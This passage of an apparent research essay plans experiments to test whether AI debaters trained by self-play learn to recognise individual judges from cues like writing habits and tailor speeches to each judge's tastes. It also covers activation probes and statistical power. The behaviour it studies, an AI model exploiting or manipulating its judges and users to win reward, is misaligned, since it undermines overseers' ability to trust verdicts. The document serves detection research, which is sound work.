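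A classifier can also use the debater's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it reads and writes. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain information about the judge, but this does not show that the debater uses it. If Dev types without capitals, the activations of almost any language model that reads his question, even one that has never taken part in a debate, will probably reflect the missing capitals. Geva and colleagues likewise needed separate experiments to show that BERT could recognize writers and that knowing the writer improved its answers.

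Researchers could train a classifier to identify the judge from the debater's activations, then do the same for the debater's starting version to see whether training made the judge easier to identify. To find out whether the debater uses this information, they could alter the activations that the classifier relies on and see whether the speeches change. If the classifier fails, the debater may still have usable information about the judge that the classifier is too simple to find.

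### How many debates?

Small differences in win rate take many debates to detect. Researchers commonly accept a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist and want an 80% chance of finding one that does. For two separate groups of debates with win rates near 50%, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 + 0.25) / difference²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen error rates, and 0.25 is the variance of a single debate's outcome when a win and a loss are equally likely. Detecting a five-point gap takes about 1,570 debates per group, and detecting a ten-point gap takes about 390. Detecting the matching advantage of 22.5 points would take only about 40 debates for each of the four combinations of cues and judge.

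Published comparisons of judges can be small. In *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025), a Gemini judge gave an AI system the win in 17 of 20 debates against human-written cases. Two other models then judged the same 20 transcripts. With so few debates, the 95% confidence interval around the 85% win rate runs from about 64% to 95%, and one changed verdict moves the rate by five points.

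Comparing two judges takes fewer debates if both read the same speeches, as in that study. If their verdicts have a correlation of 0.5, about 785 shared debates are enough to detect a five-point gap, half as many as each judge would need with separate debates. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends this kind of pairing for comparing two models on the same questions.

Repeating a question has the opposite effect, because debates about the same question tend to turn out alike. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error was three times as large after accounting for the similarity among answers on the same passage. Offsetting that would take about nine times as much data. If debates on the same question always had the same result, a hundred of them would give no more information than one.

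### Why more debates can't replace more judges

Many debates can show whether one debater learned to target Anna and Dev, but not how often debaters learn to target judges in general, because Anna and Dev are only two people. Biologists face the same problem when they play recorded calls to monkeys. *Bioacoustic Field Research*, a guide to such experiments, warns that testing one animal 20 times with each of two calls gives a sample size of one, not 20.

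Suppose the benefit of matching speeches to judges varies from judge to judge with a standard deviation of 15 points. With four judges, the average benefit would typically shift by 7.5 points depending on which judges took part, even after a million debates, and it would have to reach about 24 points to be statistically significant. With 40 judges, it would typically shift by about 2.4 points, and an average of about five points would be significant.

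*Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* points out that when a sample of people responds to a sample of items, adding people without adding items raises the chance of detecting an effect only up to a limit, which may be low. The same is true of adding debate questions without adding judges. An analysis therefore has to treat both the judges and the questions as samples. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* notes that analyzing the two separately doesn't keep false positives at the intended rate.

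*Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018) recommends at least 1,600 observations per condition for experiments that measure reaction times, such as 40 people responding to 40 items. This is a rough target for debate studies, which may need more because a verdict carries less information than a reaction time.

Researchers with 40 judges could study small judge pools by training ten debaters, each with its own pool of four. This would show how much the results vary between training runs. In the puzzle experiments by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, some runs learned to switch tools and others didn't, so a single debater that failed to target its judges would be weak evidence that others would fail too.

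### A first experiment with model judges

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains debaters with several recurring judges and then tests whether the debaters recognize each one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) notes that researchers have done little to test debate with multiple judges. Using models as judges would make a first attempt affordable, and researchers could choose each judge's preferences in advance.

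The four judges could be copies of one model, each with a private instruction to favor a different style, such as statistics, stories, moral appeals or expert opinion. Using the same model keeps their ability similar. Before training, the researchers would show each judge the same arguments in all four styles to measure its preferences. Suppose a judge's favored style wins 70% of debates against the starting model and the other styles each win 45%. A debater that used one style for every judge would win 51.25% overall, while one that recognized each judge and used its favored style would win 70%.

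Each judge would open the debate with a short question. The debaters would not see the judge's name or ID, but each judge would have a harmless writing habit, such as omitting capitals or starting with a greeting. The researchers would assign habits and debate topics at random, so that neither would by itself reveal a judge's taste. The debaters could then learn which habit went with which taste only from verdicts, like the chatbot that learned to exploit users who liked red.

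*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an evaluation method with safeguards that would be useful here, including a case with no real effect, cases with a known effect, and limits set in advance for what counts as no difference. The debate experiment could include them by training three sets of debaters:

- For the main set, each writing habit always belongs to the same judge.
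- For a second set, the habits are shuffled before every debate, so they carry no information. A matching advantage here would reveal a mistake in the test.
- For a third set, the debaters are told which judge is deciding. If even these debaters don't adapt, the training was too short or the tastes were too weak, and a negative result in the main set would mean little.

After self-play training, the researchers would freeze each debater and run all four tests against the starting model on new questions. The held-out judges should include some with familiar tastes but new writing habits, and some with the reverse. A debater that had learned to tell stories to judges who omitted capital letters would do the same with a new judge who typed that way, even if that judge disliked stories.

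The researchers should repeat the tests on versions saved during training, since a debater may fit the pool's average taste before it learns to tell judges apart. Tests on the starting model alone wouldn't predict the outcome. Eshuijs and colleagues found that three models of different sizes initially treated exploitable users no worse than others, but differed substantially by the end of training.

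Testing this seems to require a manageable amount of training. Arnesen and colleagues trained their eight-billion-parameter debater on about 15,000 pairs of speeches, which would be almost 4,000 pairs per judge if divided among four judges. Eshuijs and colleagues' chatbots learned to exploit users in runs with only 600 conversations, although those users were of just two types.

If the debaters learned to use perfect cues, the researchers could make the cues less reliable. They could also return to a pool in which three judges share a taste and Dev disagrees, and check whether the debaters ignore cues too weak to be worth using. They could train some debaters without an opponent to see whether having one makes targeting less likely.

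Model judges with assigned tastes would probably be more consistent than people, which is one reason to repeat the experiment with human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* gives another. Most of the human verdicts would be needed for training. If 40 people each judged a thousand debates during training, that would take 40,000 verdicts. The swap test would take 3,200 more if each person judged 40 debates with matching speeches and 40 with mismatched ones. For comparison, Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 human judgments for their study.
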